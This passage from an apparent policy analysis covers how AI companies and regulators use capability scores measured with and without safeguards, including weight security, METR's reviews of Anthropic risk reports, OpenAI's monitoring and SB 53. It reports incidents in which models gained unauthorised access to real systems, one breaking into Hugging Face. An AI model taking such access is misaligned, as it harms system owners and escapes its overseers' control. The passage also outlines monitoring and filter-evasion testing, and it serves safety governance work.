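| Starting internal use | Unmitigated for exempt staff, mitigated for other staff; for agents, capability plus tendency to cause harm | A list of exemptions, checks that filters work on every internal route, tests of the version the agents run on | A model does something the company thought it couldn't, or staff get answers that filters should have blocked |
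| Opening an API | Mitigated for ordinary customers, unmitigated for exempt ones | Attempts to get round the filters, with the effort they took | The testers made no attempt at evasion, or the company has loosened the filters since |
| Publishing the weights | Unmitigated, after malicious fine-tuning | Scores at several retraining budgets, a margin for better methods, a comparison with models people can already download | The tested version still refused requests, or outsiders restore a capability for less than the testers spent |

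An assessor deciding how to protect Mythos 5's weights would use its ExploitBench score of 78%. The same score applies to staff who use the model without filters. For ordinary Fable 5 customers, the assessor would use the score of about 40% and the results of the evasion tests. A decision about publishing the weights would require testing the model again after fine-tuning it on hacking tasks, and the new score could be higher than 78%.

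A company has to decide how securely to store a model's weights before it has a final capability score, so it has to start with a forecast, test intermediate versions, and tighten security if those versions do better than expected.

The decision on internal use can go wrong when it rests on a capability estimate that is too low, as happened at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

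OpenAI's new monitoring samples every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. It adds roughly 20% to computing costs, and OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The added cost gives a company a reason to want a model to fall below the capability threshold, so an outside check on the capability estimate is most useful when the score is close to that threshold.

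### What companies published in 2025 and what has changed

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues reviewed what six companies had disclosed about dangerous capabilities.

| Company and models | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Scores and methods | Scores and methods |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds | None |
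| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | Tests of dangerous capabilities, but no specific refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear: one sentence reporting no meaningful help to malicious actors | Unclear: the same sentence |
| Alibaba, Qwen | None | A basic test of whether the model complied with harmful requests |
| DeepSeek, V3 | None | None |

The paper found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, that they used different methods and terms, and that many of their results were too vague for a policymaker to use. Anthropic didn't define "low-refusal", for example, and Meta described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails" even though the models still refused requests.

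Fine-tuning complicates the API row of the decision table. Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 through its cloud service with no restrictions on the training data. Bowen and colleagues considered it trivial for those customers to remove the safeguards, even though the weights never left Google. A company that offers fine-tuning therefore needs to test what customers can get from the model after they retrain it.

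The researchers also showed how an outsider might use both figures. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough that the models would not refuse them. The scores gave a lower bound on each model's knowledge. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

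| Model | Chemistry questions correct | Dangerous requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70% to 75% | 10% to 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70% to 75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10% to 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10% to 15% |

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, applied limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they call arbitrary. By those limits, o1 could be safe behind an API if OpenAI protected its weights, and GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might have been safe even with wider access. With a knowledge limit of 80%, all four models would pass on capability. The test used only 39 requests, so 15% compliance is about six answers, and the results are more useful for showing how the method works than for judging the models.

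Bowen and colleagues argue for reporting results both with and without safeguards because each leaves a different question open. A company that shows only that its model lacks a dangerous capability hasn't shown that its safeguards would work on a more capable successor. If it reports only that the model reliably refuses, nobody can plan for a jailbreak or a theft. They say the tests should also help people decide what to protect and what to improve next, in answer to the objection a developer could raise that one convincing argument for safety is enough to release a model.

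Disclosure has since improved at at least some companies. Anthropic's June 2026 system card and OpenAI's gpt-oss study both included results with and without safeguards, although Anthropic left out separate cyber scores for Fable 5. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind was still disclosing very little about its safeguards in 2025.

Some outside testers also have better access now. In early 2025, they mostly had to test public versions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes AISI's tests of Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards disabled. Testers without such an arrangement may be worse off than before, since Fable 5's filters stopped several of them from completing even ordinary evaluations. The method of asking mild questions works only if the filters allow them.

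### How company rules use the two figures

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI planned to rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after mitigation. It planned separate ratings for cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The tests before mitigation included versions of the model fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse.

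OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after mitigation was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. A rating of high before mitigation required stronger protection against theft. This was close to the decision table, because OpenAI based storage decisions on capability before mitigation and release decisions on capability after it. The drawback was that a single rating after mitigation combined what the model could do with how well OpenAI thought its safeguards worked.

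The April 2025 version dropped the paired ratings and kept two thresholds, High and Critical, defined by capability. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI makes its case for the safeguards separately, so good filters can make a model acceptable to release but can't lower its capability rating.

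OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, applies these rules to the first model it has designated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to argue that its safeguards brought Astra down to medium before releasing it. Under the current rules, Astra stays Critical and OpenAI has to show that the safeguards are sufficient. The current rules make the model's capability clearer, but still leave OpenAI a lot of room to judge what counts as sufficient.

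In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the models the company was building. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, already separates safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment for external use.

Google DeepMind's framework also starts with the capability levels at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google considers the security of the weights and, before external release, whether the model's safeguards reduce the risk enough.

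Anthropic has capability thresholds too, but its risk reports end with a rating of the risk that remains after safeguards, so it could raise its February rating after finding that some classifiers had been off, although the models' capabilities hadn't changed. A Google capability level can't be compared directly with an Anthropic risk rating, because "low" from Anthropic could mean a weak model or a dangerous one with good safeguards.

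### What METR's agreement rested on

A review that METR published in October 2026 is a good example of how to find out what a claim of low risk depends on. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

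They described the risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the private version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A risk rating can be low because a model has limited capability, behaves well or is effectively controlled, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about each. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from known misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but considers harm from unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

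The grounds for a risk rating matter because some hold for longer than others. Suppose two companies each expect one harmful attempt a year. The first company's model could do 2 units of harm, and its controls stop half of it. The second company's model could do 100 units, and its controls stop 99%. Both companies therefore expect 1 unit of harm a year. If both move to a model that could do 100 units and keep the same controls, the first company's expected harm rises to 50 units and the second's stays at 1. If METR is right, Anthropic is more like the first company, and its rating needs rechecking with every stronger model.

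The review has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

METR relied on limited capability in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, its agreement rested partly on weeks of public use without major incidents. That record is some evidence of how the model behaves with ordinary customers, but not of what a thief could do with the weights.

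The capability argument also gets harder to make once models do too well on the tests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR didn't think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion.

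The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence because its best task-based tests were saturated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

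When a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the score is only a lower bound on its capability. An assessor should then ask for a harder test or treat the capability as present.

### Objections to reporting unmitigated capability

Publishing what a model can do without safeguards could help attackers. They can use a high score to identify which weights are worth stealing, and they might learn from detailed results which prompts or tools work. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies publish at least whether a model has crossed each threshold, and give the detailed methods and results to a trusted government institute. The institute could then publish a summary. Bowen and colleagues also want governments to have access to the models without safeguards.

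Companies can also let independent assessors see the details. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors work in a secure environment at OpenAI, with rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. If a company already advertises its model's hacking scores, plainly stating that the model has crossed a threshold would give attackers very little new information.

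But confidential review leaves the public dependent on the reviewer's judgment. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. This is different from a concern about attackers, and an assessor should ask a company which concern applies to each redaction.

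Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, outside scientists could help set standards, and readers could tell whether an evaluator had done a good job. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, and her argument seems right for evidence about monitoring or agents' behaviour. It is weaker for biological weapons, where publishing the successful answers might be dangerous.

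Developers might also complain that the unmitigated figure doesn't reflect good safeguards. A company that spent heavily on classifiers would get the same score as one that had none. If a regulator looked only at that score, this would be unfair and would give companies less reason to build classifiers. Reporting results both with and without safeguards solves most of the problem. In the chemistry test, o1 and GPT-4o showed about the same level of knowledge, but o1 fulfilled far fewer dangerous requests, so its result for API use was much better.

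For weight theft and open release, a classifier still doesn't count as reducing risk, but data filtering does if its effects persist after retraining, because it lowers the capability figure measured without safeguards.

Unmitigated capability can overstate expected harm, so a company should report it alongside the chance of access, as in the earlier sum over access routes. Test conditions can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that breaks into a simulated system may fail against real defenders who notice the attack. But scores can also be too low, and an assessor shouldn't assume that these errors cancel out.

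Finally, tests without safeguards can themselves do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real systems. In each case, the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

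Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of these incidents. In August, Anthropic discovered the fourth in transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. That partly answers the congressional questions about how complete the original review was.

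These incidents are a strong reason to test models in properly isolated systems. AISI, for example, no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. But the incidents don't justify testing only the filtered version of a model, since thieves and exempt staff would still have the unfiltered one.

### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these internal-use risks to the state every three months, unless they set another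 reasonable schedule.

SB 53 doesn't specify a minimum security level or which capability figure to use, so developers have a lot of freedom in what they promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. The post also discusses a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would override significant parts of state law, so a company relying on SB 53 should check whether Congress has changed the company's obligations.

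Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them starting a year later.

The Code is more specific than SB 53 on weight security. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, with non-state outsiders and insiders as the minimum, which roughly matches RAND's SL3. They must protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already available for download, which is a marginal-risk test. Signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office, normally within five days.

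Bowen and colleagues welcomed the Code's second draft because it explicitly required companies to compare risk with and without mitigations. In the final Code, signatories also agree to give independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

The Code covers internal use less directly than SB 53 does. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, but the AI Act mainly applies to models that companies put on the EU market. A model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company uses internally and doesn't plan to release, may therefore never need a full report under the Code, even if staff use it without safeguards every day.
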